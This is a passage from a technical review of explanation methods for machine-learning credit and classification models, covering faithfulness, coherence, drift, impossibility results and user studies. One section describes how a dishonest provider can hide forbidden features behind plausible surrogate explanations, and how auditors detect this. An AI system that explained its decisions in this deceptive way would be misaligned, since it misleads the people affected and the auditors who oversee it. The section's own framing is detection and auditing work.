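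Even without overlap, the lender could refuse someone its own model would approve. This would happen to C if B had never applied, because C would then fall only in A's patch. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines an explanation's "local loss" as the share of cases in its region for which the explanation and the model give different decisions. If applicants were spread evenly over A's patch, 90 percent would have debt above 40 percent, and a fifth of those would have a history of at least four years. A's rule would therefore override the model for 18 percent of the people in the patch, which is its local loss.

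The strategy makes explanations perfectly faithful by changing the decisions to fit them. This can make the decisions worse, because A's rule was fitted to the model's outputs and not to whether people repaid. A simple rule might occasionally correct a mistake in the model, but the lender would have trouble finding out, because it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. A poor explanation given to an early applicant such as A will also determine the decisions for people who apply years later.

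The lender can limit the damage by creating a patch only after checking its local loss, and by making patches smaller where the loss is high. Smaller patches leave more decisions to the model, so fewer people can rely on what the lender told A.

### When the model changes

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, so a contradiction can appear even for the same applicant. Dix and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the decision changes, as when a doctor revises a diagnosis after reading new research. In the second, the decision stays the same but the reason changes. Their example is a nutritionist who used to recommend a varied diet for its vitamins and now recommends it for its effect on gut bacteria.

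Retraining on similar data is enough to cause such changes. *ReasonX* reports a test in which researchers split a data set on people's incomes in half and trained a small decision tree on each half, using the same settings. Some explanations of what would have led to a different prediction were valid for the first tree but not fully valid for the second.

Old explanations may remain useful for some time. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compares explanations from an older model with those from a current one by altering the features that each explanation identifies and measuring how much the current model's score changes. The older explanations had about three quarters of the effect of the current model's own, so a lender that reused them would lose some faithfulness at once. This gap did not grow over successive periods.

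A lender can also monitor how its explanations change. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a simple score for a single input as 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the distance between the explanations before and after retraining, so identical explanations score 1.

Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose a temporal consistency index for a whole series of explanations. Let Fₜ be the median SHAP value of one feature, such as debt, among the applicants in period t. The method predicts each value from the earlier ones:

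F̂ₜ = (1 − λ) × F̂ₜ₋₁ + λ × Fₜ₋₁ + β × dₜ₋₁

The prediction combines the previous prediction with the latest actual value and adds a correction for the recent trend d. The analyst chooses the weights λ and β. The next step divides the prediction error by s, a measure of how much the series normally varies (its median absolute deviation), and the index then averages the results:

rₜ = (Fₜ − F̂ₜ) / s

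TCI = 1 − average of rₜ² / (τ² + rₜ²)

A score of 1 means that the series is perfectly predictable, and a smaller τ makes the index more sensitive to small errors.

Suppose debt's median contribution over five quarters is −25, −24, −26, −25 and −15 points. With λ = 1 and β = 0, each prediction is the previous quarter's value, so the errors are 1, −2, 1 and 10. Here s is 1, so with τ = 2 the four terms in the average are 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.96, and the index is 0.53. The last quarter accounts for just over half of the lost consistency, so the lender can investigate that quarter first.

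Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data that alternated between stable and unstable periods. They trained two models on the first part of the data and applied them to nine later windows without retraining. Both models remained accurate throughout. In the results they present for one feature, the explanations for stable periods changed little, while those for unstable periods jumped when the data changed. The index also revealed a difference between the models that their accuracy did not, with one verbal summary of the explanations scoring 0.58 for one model and 0.46 for the other. The experiment shows that the index can detect the effects of changing data, but it doesn't test the effects of a changing model because neither model was retrained.

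The index also measures how predictable the explanations are, which is slightly different from whether the lender keeps a commitment. Because the prediction follows trends, a lender's main reason could shift gradually from income to debt over several years and still get a high score, yet an applicant who compared her first letter with her latest would find that they disagreed. A low score may only reflect a real change in the model. The applicant would benefit more if the lender checked her old letter against the new model and told her when it no longer applied.

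### Coherent answers from a dishonest lender

The lender in the example has been honest so far, but Chater and Myers concede that a system could pass every consistency check and still be unreliable or deceptive. In Cheat Mastermind, for example, the hider keeps changing the pattern while giving scores that are all consistent with one another. Paulino-Passos and Toni likewise note that a system could use its memory of past explanations to avoid being caught.

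Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online provider that lies about its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a forbidden reason and gives them an acceptable one. The provider decides with a model that uses forbidden features. It then constructs a second model that ignores those features but gives the same decision for this person, and explains that model instead. Such a model is easy to find, because for a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible models without the forbidden features would give any particular person the same answer. Someone who sees only her own explanation cannot detect the deception.

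In Le Merrer and Trédan's example, the bouncer refuses a 62-year-old in disguise and says that the club doesn't admit people in disguise. A 49-year-old in the same disguise then gets in. They call two such people, who are identical in every permitted feature but receive different decisions, an incoherent pair. They prove that a model has at least one incoherent pair if and only if it uses forbidden features.

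Finding a pair that reveals a model's use of forbidden features can take a long time. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a German data set of 1,000 credit applicants and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. They then gave each of 50 applicants the forbidden features of the other 49. The decision changed in 4.25 percent of these swaps. When they swapped only sex and status, it changed in 0.27 percent. To be 99 percent sure of detecting this in a similar model, a tester would need to check more than a hundred pairs in the first case and around two thousand in the second.

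These results show that a single plausible explanation is no evidence against a lender hiding a forbidden reason. They do not show that lenders commonly hide such reasons, or that detection is always this hard. These networks depended only slightly on the forbidden features, so their decisions rarely changed. A model that relied heavily on age would be easier to catch. The test also misses a model that uses postcode as a substitute for ethnicity if postcode is a permitted feature, because such a model has no incoherent pairs.

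The test also doesn't use the wording of the explanations, because it only compares decisions. But the wording can make a tester's job easier. If the bouncer says that nobody in disguise may enter, any disguised guest who gets in proves him wrong, even if she differs from the refused guest in other ways. Broad explanations are therefore easier to refute, which supports Chater and Myers' view that an explanation should commit the speaker to something. A dishonest lender thus has a reason to make its explanations as narrow as possible. Le Merrer and Trédan describe the extreme, an explanation that amounts to "because it is specifically you", which no other case can contradict.

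Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that explanations covering small regions are hard to check. They imagine applicants or a consumer group pooling their decisions and explanations to check whether each explanation matches the model throughout its region. This requires several people in the same region, and their proof shows that the number of cases needed rises as the regions shrink. With many features, regions can be tiny. If a model uses 20 independent features and an explanation covers half the range of each, about one applicant in a million falls inside its region. In a pool of 100,000 people, most would have nobody to compare themselves with. Shapley values are even harder to check this way because they don't state a region or a rule.

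One advantage of dialogue over pooling letters is that the applicant can choose her questions. She can ask what the lender would have decided had she been 30, instead of having to find someone who differs from her only in age. Le Merrer and Trédan found that inserting random values for one forbidden feature at a time changed the decision in 8.09 percent of cases, nearly twice the rate for swapping all four features between real applicants. But the provider might recognise invented profiles and answer them differently, or limit how many questions each person can ask.

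Sharing explanations can also expose a lender that tells different people different things. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) considers a decision-maker who explains one decision to two people by citing a different principle to each, despite having used only one of them. Neither person can detect this alone, but they may discover it if they compare explanations or if the decision-maker must stay consistent over several decisions.

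Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that effective auditing requires more access to the model than applicants have. With that access, an auditor could test a lender's rule on as many invented applicants as needed. But even then the lender may have chosen its explanations selectively. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a provider who secretly avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status. Once it knew which cases the auditor would examine, the provider might be able to name a respectable selection rule that would have produced the same explanations in all those cases. A regulator could make this harder by requiring lenders to register their selection rule, and the region each explanation covers, before they send the first letter.

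## Whether the conflict can be avoided

Each of the lender's four options has a drawback. Better methods might remove these drawbacks, or the lender's requirements might be incompatible. Several mathematical results bear on this question, but what they rule out depends heavily on their assumptions.

### What a smaller region buys

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a surrogate by its faithfulness, complexity and coverage. For a given coverage, greater faithfulness usually requires greater complexity. In one of their toy examples, a decision tree with seven leaves agreed with the model on 92 percent of all inputs, and higher agreement requires a bigger tree. They argue that covering a smaller region eases this trade-off. On a well-chosen part of the input space, a seven-leaf tree should match the model at least as well, or a smaller tree might reach 92 percent.

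If faithfulness is measured by the largest error, a surrogate that is within 5 points for every applicant is also within 5 points for every renter. The best surrogate for renters alone is therefore at least as faithful to the model for them, and it may be more faithful because it doesn't have to fit homeowners.

The proof fails for average error, which can rise when the region shrinks. In the earlier example, where 10 percent of applicants had new accounts, the best single line had an average error of 0.12. If the lender considers only a smaller group with equal numbers of new and established accounts, the best line is flat and its average error is 0.33. A smaller region helps only if it leaves out the source of the difficulty, which is why so much of the work in regional methods goes into choosing boundaries.

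Poyiadzi and colleagues also checked how much surrogates vary. For each of many radii, they fitted 500 linear classifiers, each to a fresh sample of 200 points from the circle. The classifiers varied slightly more as the circle grew. In a test on diabetes data, surrogates for smaller neighbourhoods tended to be more accurate and to use fewer features. So in these tests a small region improved everything except coverage. (LIME's loss of stability in narrow neighbourhoods did not arise, because every sample came from inside the circle and counted equally.)

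If a lender insists on full coverage, no method can produce an explanation that is both simpler than the model and correct on every input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs. Suppose that program has a million bits and an explanation has only 10,000. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would be a shorter program with the same outputs, which contradicts the assumption that the million-bit program is the shortest. The explanation must therefore be wrong on at least one input.

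The proof doesn't establish how often the explanation fails. It might fail on only one unusual input that no applicant will ever present. The size of the model's file doesn't show how complex its computation is either, because a network with a million parameters may compute something simple, such as the two-part rule for new and established accounts. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program that performs the same computation, so a lender usually can't tell how close it is to the limit.

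Rao also finds that the complexity needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for models whose outputs change at a limited rate. To illustrate the scale, a grid with ten steps per feature has 100 cells for two features and 10 billion for ten. Models with a convenient structure need far less complexity.

### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and the usual sampling version of SHAP, have the same basic form. Each fits a simple model g, from a class G such as linear models, to f in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error ℓ.

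Their "no free lunch" theorem uses the distance between the model and the whole class of simple models:

d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest error ℓ(f, g, x) over all inputs x

The distance d(f, G) is the largest error that the best simple model in G makes when approximating the model f. The theorem states that however well an explanation from G fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). This is because every g in G has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input, and one can always choose a neighbourhood that includes that input.

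In the account example, every straight line has a squared error of at least 1 for some account. The line with slope +1 is exact for established accounts, but it predicts a score of 1 for the most active new account, whose score is −1, so the squared error is 4.

The theorem requires that the error measure be zero only when f and g agree, and that f lie outside G. If f is itself a straight line, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Han and colleagues use this exception to test explanation methods, which should recover the model whenever it is simple enough. They trained a linear regression on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization and explained 100 of its predictions. Two methods based on the model's slope returned its true weights. LIME and SHAP instead returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which changes from one case to the next.

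The theorem also allows the second neighbourhood to extend far from the applicant, to cases where nobody would use her explanation. It therefore doesn't prove that the explanations of two similar people must conflict, and a lender can still fit a new line for each neighbourhood. The theorem only shows that no single explanation from G is the best one for every set of inputs it might be meant to cover.

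When analysts compare explanation methods by disturbing features, the type of disturbance largely determines which method does best. Han and colleagues ranked features with each method, disturbed the lowest-ranked ones, and measured how much a neural network's output changed. If a ranking is good, the output should change little. LIME and SHAP did best when the disturbance set features to zero, and gradient-based methods did best when it added random noise. The pattern was the same on home-equity loan data.

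### What one explanation implies about other cases

An applicant uses an explanation to draw conclusions about cases other than her own. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when she is justified in doing so. They start with all the models she considers possible that give her the score she received. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases.

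Suppose a lender tells an applicant whose debt is 45 percent of her income that, near that level, each extra percentage point lowers her score by 2. If the model could be any smooth function, she still can't be certain of anything about her score at 46 percent. The model could have a slope of −2 in a tiny area around her and make any predictions for other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP applied to decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a model could match the explanations for any finite number of applicants in the same way.

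The explanation becomes informative if she also knows how fast the slope can change. If it can change by at most 0.1 for each point of debt, two more points will lower her score by between 3.8 and 4.2. A lender that knew such a limit could print it in the letter. A rule that holds without exception in a stated region is informative too, even for very complex trees.

The definition counts only certainties. A rule that is right for 99 percent of the people it covers is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, since any particular person might be in the other 1 percent, but most applicants would still find it useful. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic account to later work. Their result is most worrying for someone who wants to contest a decision and needs a conclusion the lender cannot dispute.

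### Why short reasons from a sample can clash

A recent default is a sufficient reason for refusing a loan if every applicant with a recent default is refused. Lenders usually can't check this for every possible applicant, so they check a sample. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) proves that relying on a sample can force explanations to contradict one another.

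They represent an applicant x as a set of facts, one for each feature, and a reason E as a smaller set of facts. D is the sample, and L(x) is the set of reasons the lender gives applicant x. Five of their requirements matter here.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The reason is true of the applicant | E ⊆ x |
| Validity | Nobody in the sample fits the reason but got a different decision | No y in D has E ⊆ y and f(y) ≠ f(x) |
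| Success | Every applicant in the sample gets a reason | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Irreducibility | Every condition is needed | For each condition c in E, some y in D has E ∖ {c} ⊆ y and f(y) ≠ f(x) |
| Coherence | Reasons for different decisions never fit the same person | If f(x) ≠ f(x′), then E ∪ E′ gives some feature two different values |

Each requirement is reasonable, but no method can guarantee feasibility, success, irreducibility and coherence together for every model and sample. (Validity needs no separate mention, because feasibility, success and coherence imply it.)

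Two explanations can both be valid in a sample and still clash on someone outside it. Suppose a lender refuses a person who has neither a steady job nor savings, and approves a person who has both. In a sample of just these two people, "refused because there is no steady job" and "approved because there are savings" are both valid. But both reasons also apply to someone with savings and no steady job, for whom the first predicts a refusal and the second an approval.

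The lender could have avoided this by citing the same feature twice. "Refused because there is no steady job" and "approved because there is a steady job" can never fit the same person. To prove the theorem, Amgoud and colleagues therefore needed a sample in which no choice of reasons works. Theirs has three people and three outcomes, which could be these:

| Applicant | Steady job | Savings | Decision |
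|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | no | yes | loan secured on the savings |
| (1,0) | yes | no | unsecured loan |
| (0,0) | no | no | refusal |

The only possible reason for the first applicant's loan is "savings". "No steady job" also describes the third applicant, who was refused, and "no steady job, but savings" includes an unnecessary condition, because nobody else in the sample has savings. By the same argument, the only possible reason for the second applicant's loan is "a steady job". Anyone with both a steady job and savings fits both reasons, which imply different loans.

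The third applicant is what removes the escape, by making it impossible to explain the first two decisions with the same feature. The proof uses three outcomes, but approvals and refusals are enough if there is a third feature:

| Applicant | Steady job | Recent default | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes | refuse |
| B | no | no | no | refuse |
| C | yes | no | no | approve |
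| D | no | no | yes | approve |

A has no job and has a guarantor, but these facts cannot explain her refusal, even together, because D has the same combination and was approved. The only irreducible reason for her refusal is the default. The only irreducible reason for the decision on C is the steady job, because everything else about C is also true of B. An applicant with a steady job and a recent default fits both reasons.

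The sample contains no such applicant, so the lender has no evidence about what the model would do. The clash indicates that at least one of the reasons is incomplete.

Some clashes are harmless. Amgoud and colleagues apply the requirements to a data set of 101 zoo animals. "It gives milk" is enough to classify the antelope as a mammal, and "it has feathers" is enough to classify the crow as a bird. These reasons clash only for an animal that has feathers and gives milk, and the data set contains none. A clash between a steady job as a reason to approve a loan and a recent default as a reason to refuse it is harder to dismiss, because people with both are easy to find.

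A larger sample can also invalidate earlier reasons. Suppose the lender has seen only two applicants. It refused one who had neither a job nor savings, and approved one who had savings but no job. The only irreducible reason for the refusal is "no savings". If the lender then approves someone with a job and no savings, that reason is no longer valid. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee both that every applicant gets a valid, irreducible reason and that earlier reasons stay valid when new data are added.

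### Checking every possible input

Reasons cannot clash if each has to hold for every possible input. If one reason guarantees a refusal and another guarantees an approval, no person can fit both, because the model would have to both refuse and approve that person.

In the last example, the lender would resolve the contradiction by testing how the model treats applicants with both a steady job and a recent default. If the model refuses them all, C's reason must include both a steady job and no recent default. If it approves them all, A's reason must include the lack of a steady job.

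The difficulty is the number of cases to check. With 30 yes-or-no features, a reason that fixes three of them leaves about 134 million combinations of the others. A computer that tests a million combinations a second would need a little over two minutes. With 60 features, the same computer would need more than 4,000 years. Testing the reason on a sample of 10,000 people instead takes at most 600,000 simple comparisons.

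Better methods can skip many combinations, but Amgoud and colleagues cite a proof that the test is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a reason, yet no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly. This limit concerns the hardest cases. Reasons for decision trees are easy to test, while exact methods for neural networks have so far worked only on fairly small networks.

A reason that must hold for every input must also hold for inputs that describe people who could not exist, and it may need extra conditions just to exclude those inputs.

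Lenders could relax the test and require a reason to hold for only, say, 95 percent of the people it describes. This makes the reason shorter but not necessarily easier to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes that finding such a reason with no unnecessary conditions is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so again no known method is always fast.

One cause is that adding a true condition to a reason can make it worse. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a new account with above-average activity. The lender refuses half of all applicants, but only 10 percent of those with above-average activity. Adding "the account is new" then raises the refusal rate to 100 percent. A program that added these conditions one at a time, in this order, would produce a worse reason before it produced a better one.

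Bassan and colleagues prove that this reversal cannot happen in the corresponding global problem of finding a set of features that is sufficient on average over all applicants. In the account example, the average rises from 50 percent with no features to 82 percent with activity and 100 percent with activity and account age. A fast method can therefore find a set with no unnecessary features, even for a neural network, if a fixed data set stands in for the population. But the result is only a list of features. "Our decisions depend on activity and account age" is true for every applicant and doesn't explain why the lender refused the new customer.

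### Longer reasons, or one tree for everybody

A lender that bases its explanations on a sample can still guarantee coherence if it gives up irreducibility. At the extreme, it could cite every fact about each applicant, but the explanation would then only describe the applicant, without identifying which facts led to the decision.

Amgoud and colleagues propose a less extreme method that uses only reasons that don't clash with any other valid reason in the sample. A computer can find such reasons quickly, but they may be very long. The antelope's reason grew from one condition to 14 of a possible 16, including having four legs, having a tail and not being venomous.

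The paper's other method fits a decision tree that matches the model on the whole sample, and takes the reasons from the tree. The antelope is again classified as a mammal because it gives milk. The crow is classified as a bird because it has feathers and gives no milk, and the added condition about milk removes the conflict between the two reasons.

The tree's reasons reliably explain the tree's predictions, but not always the model's. In the example with four loan applicants, if the tree splits on defaults first, the reason for C's approval is "a steady job and no recent default". If it splits on jobs first, the reason for A's refusal is "no steady job and a recent default". Both trees are coherent and match the sample perfectly, yet they make opposite predictions for an applicant with a steady job and a recent default. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tree is essentially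 arbitrary. A lender that can run the model should test the cases missing from the sample before choosing a tree.

An accurate tree for a complicated model may be too large to build. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid this problem by computing only the branch that an applicant follows.

Their algorithm picks each question by its effect on noise sensitivity. This is the chance that the decision changes when each feature has a small probability p of being replaced by a random value. The score of feature i is the amount by which fixing it reduces the noise sensitivity NS:

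score(i) = NS(f) − ½ × [NS(f with xᵢ = 0) + NS(f with xᵢ = 1)]

The algorithm adds the highest-scoring feature to the reason, fixes that feature at the applicant's value, and repeats up to a set depth. It then runs the model on random inputs that fit the reason. If too many get a different decision from the applicant's, the algorithm returns no explanation.

Suppose a model approves an applicant when exactly one of two facts is true, and ignores all her other features. With p = 0.1, the noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing either fact lowers it to 0.05, so each fact scores 0.045, while the other features score zero. Blanc and colleagues contrast this scoring with a popular method that adds whichever condition most improves a rule's accuracy. Neither fact improves accuracy alone, so that method may add every irrelevant feature before it finds the right pair.

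The applicants' reasons are consistent with one another because they all come from the same tree. Any two branches that end in different decisions require different answers to at least one question, so no applicant can match both. In practice, the lender would also have to reuse the same random samples, since new ones could change the choice between two features with nearly equal scores.

The algorithm succeeds for most applicants but not all, and each reason may be wrong for a small share of the people it describes. The proof covers only yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to take either value, which real applicants' features are not. The bound on the length of the reasons doesn't depend on the total number of features, but one of its terms grows with the ninth power of the required accuracy, so halving the permitted error multiplies that term by 512. The result proves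 that coherent local explanations don't always require a readable global one, but it doesn't guarantee reasons short enough for a letter.

### When features do not interact

The conflict also disappears for models that simply add up a separate contribution from each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), plus a constant

Statisticians call this a generalised additive model. Each contribution can follow any curve. For example, debt might have no effect up to 40 percent of income and a steep effect above that.

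Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the usual form of SHAP recovers an additive model's curves exactly, up to a constant for each feature. Two applicants with the same debt therefore get the same SHAP value for debt, however else they differ. One chart per feature gives a complete global explanation, and each local explanation consists of one point from every chart. When they trained an additive model on US travel data and ran a standard SHAP program on it, the values fell almost exactly on the model's curve.

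Interactions between features break this link. In the earlier example of an applicant with high debt and a short credit history, the two problems together subtract 10 points more than they would separately. The Shapley formula assigns half of those points to debt, so debt gets −25, whereas it would get −20 for an applicant with the same debt and a long history. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values always divide interactions equally among the features involved. They add that one applicant's values are not enough to tell whether the model has interactions.

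An explanation can instead list the interactions separately, and Bordt and von Luxburg define a series of methods that do so. This makes the explanation longer. Ten features have 45 pairs, so an explanation that covers each feature and each pair has up to 55 numbers, and one that covers every combination has up to 1,023.

Bordt and von Luxburg also reject Han and colleagues' description of Shapley values as local approximations. The disagreement is mainly about the word "local". The approximation behind SHAP uses copies of the applicant's data with some features replaced by typical values, and these copies may be very different from the original. Her Shapley values give little indication of what would happen if her debt rose by one point. Günther and colleagues prove that this holds even for additive models, if the curves can have any number of steps. The lender has to show the applicant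 the curve, or at least the part near her.

### Using a model that needs no surrogate

If some models are easy to explain coherently, a lender could use one of those to make its decisions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders should do this. She thinks that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model and that any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. An applicant who cannot tell when an explanation is wrong has little reason to trust it.

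The argument is convincing for a global surrogate and is consistent with Rao's proof, but it is weaker for local explanations. For example, the ten answers that determine an applicant's path through a large decision tree explain her result perfectly, but they cannot replace the tree.

Rudin also warns that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The surrogate relied on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and that a linear model may not capture how it uses them. Nobody outside the company could check which features COMPAS used, but a bail model that judges can read would show them.

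Rudin gives the example of three rules about age and past crimes that predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make an error in 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

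Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that it has other uses. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that local explanations can reveal details a global account would miss, and that people also draw overconfident conclusions from explanations given by human experts. It recommends testing explanations and stating their limits. This is a good defence of explanations as a research tool, but it doesn't help an applicant whose letter gives the wrong reason.

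*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the critics' view that an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning only by chance. This is too strong a claim about outputs, because analysts fit surrogate models to the outputs and can measure how closely they match. It is fairer as a claim about which features the model uses, as the COMPAS dispute illustrates.

Whether the conflict can be avoided therefore depends largely on how much less accurate interpretable models are. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features, such as a loan application. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, and understanding the results led to much larger gains because it exposed errors in the data.

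*XNNTab* (2025) partly supports her. It compares models on seven data sets by their F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. XGBoost, a widely used black box that combines many trees, beat the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree on all seven. The gap was between 0.015 and 0.036 on four data sets, but 0.04, 0.10 and 0.19 on the others. A neural network designed to be interpretable did much better than those two models, slightly beating XGBoost on one data set and never trailing it by more than 0.064.

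*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many features. Training time may be another drawback. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train.

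Even an interpretable type of model can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models that include pairs of features often learn charts so irregular that experts cannot compare them with what they know. Restricting each chart to a single smooth bump made the charts simpler. On six data sets, the restricted models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

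A lender has the kind of data for which Rudin's advice works best, and it can train both kinds of model to measure any loss of accuracy. If the interpretable model is nearly as accurate, the lender has little reason to keep a black box and defend a surrogate. If it is much less accurate, the lender has to weigh more bad loans and mistaken refusals against better explanations.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

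The conflict between faithfulness and coherence is unavoidable only under certain conditions.

| What the lender wants | Can it have this? | What it can do instead, or what it must pay |
|---|---|---|
| One account that is simpler than the shortest program for the model and never wrong | No | Accept some errors or cover fewer applicants |
| One straight line that is accurate everywhere, for a model that is not a straight line | No | Use several lines and say where each applies |
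| A guarantee, from a sample alone, of reasons that always exist, contain nothing superfluous and never clash | No | Allow longer reasons or test the model on more cases |
| Reasons that hold for every possible input and never clash | Yes | Possibly enormous computing time, and sometimes longer reasons |
| Local reasons that all come from one very large tree | Yes, with proof only for simplified data | Some errors, and no reason for some applicants |
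| The same contribution from a given level of debt for everyone | Yes, if the model is additive | Lower accuracy if interactions matter |

No explanation method can guarantee any of the three combinations, but they can still occur in particular cases. A model may be simple, or a sample may happen to produce short reasons that never clash. The theorems don't establish how often this happens for real lenders, which only tests on their own models and applicants can show.

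The theorems also don't establish how long an explanation can be before people stop using it, and what must be given up for coherence depends mostly on that length. Adding a second condition to one of the letters removes the contradiction between the job and the default, and most applicants could follow that letter. A letter with 14 conditions would be just as coherent, but few applicants would remember it.

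## What people learn from local and global explanations

The length at which people stop using an explanation depends on the readers, so it has to be measured in experiments. Some experiments test what people have understood, for example by asking them to predict the model's output on a new case. Success at this is called simulatability. Others ask people how well they think they understand the model, how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how much they trust the model. The two kinds of measure can give different results. For example, a loan applicant may be satisfied with the letter explaining the lender's decision but be unable to predict whether the lender would approve her brother.

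The result of a prediction test also depends on what people can see while they answer. People who can see the explanation of the new case only need to read it correctly, while those who have seen only explanations of earlier cases must have learned something general from them. In Bo and colleagues' house-price experiment, local explanations were useful for the first task but much less useful for the second.

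### Predicting a classifier's answer

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Many of the pictures were hard even for people to label, such as one of a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

The explanations scored six concepts, including "striped", "horse shape" and "savannah", by how much each contributed to the answer "zebra". The global explanation showed the scores for zebra pictures in general, and the local explanation showed them for the picture in question. Everyone also received basic facts about the classifier, such as its accuracy and a few sample predictions.

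| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy of their guesses | Agreement among them (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The global explanation alone didn't help. The drop from 0.69 to 0.65 is only weak evidence of harm, because the p-value was 0.03 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

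Adding local explanations clearly helped, but a local explanation can reveal the model's output for the case it describes. With Shapley values, for example, anyone can add the contributions to the baseline and get the applicant's score without knowing how the model treats debt in general. The concept scores don't add up as neatly, but they were all zero for the zebra-donkey cross, and the classifier did not predict "zebra". The experiment therefore shows that experts can read a local explanation, but not that they could predict the classifier's output for another picture without one.

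No group saw local explanations alone, so it is unclear whether the global explanation contributed to the 0.82. Some participants said they combined the two, giving more weight to a local score if the concept also mattered globally. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that a test on single, often unusual pictures may not suit global explanations.

The explanations helped least when the classifier was wrong. On the 11 pictures it mislabelled, participants' accuracy was 0.68 with no explanation and 0.74 with both kinds of explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants were unsure whether a row of zeros meant that the classifier had rejected "zebra" or that the list of concepts was incomplete.

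### Picking out the features that matter

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared local and global explanations of models that predict coronary heart disease. The models were small decision trees whose rules the researchers turned directly into sentences. Both kinds of explanation were therefore exact, and any mistakes came from the way people read them.

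The local explanation listed the conditions that led to one patient's result. The global explanation listed every rule that leads to a high-risk prediction, then named the rule that applied to the patient. Forty-nine people recruited online each read two explanations of each kind, one from a smaller tree and one from a larger tree, as well as a list of features from SHAP. After each explanation, they ticked the features they thought were important to the model. Their error was the share of all features that they wrongly ticked or left out.

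| Explanation | Error, smaller tree | Error, larger tree |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Global | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The SHAP list, which described the smaller local tree, had an error of 0.12. Larger trees led to more errors with both kinds of explanation, which supports the worry about length.

The gap between local and global explanations is harder to interpret, because the correct answer changed with the explanation. After a local explanation, the correct features were those on the patient's path through the tree, while after a global one they were all the features in the tree. In one of the paper's illustrations, a tree classifies a Mr Bender as high risk because of his weight and drinking, even though he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The tree also uses a fifth feature, HDL cholesterol, which is not on his path. Someone who ticks only the four features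 on his path gets a perfect score after the local explanation but makes an error after the global one, despite holding the same beliefs about his case.

Wording caused errors too. The explanations introduced some conditions with "even if", as in "high risk even if not a heavy smoker", and about half of the readers or more left those features out in the harder cases. Many also confused the different cholesterol measurements. The trees differed between study conditions, since each covered patients of a different age range or sex. The study is good evidence that people misread longer rule lists, but its error rates don't fairly measure how much worse a global explanation is.

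### Feeling sure before a test

Someone who has seen many local explanations may believe that she understands the whole model. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people are similarly overconfident about everyday devices, and think they know how a device works until someone asks them to explain it. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

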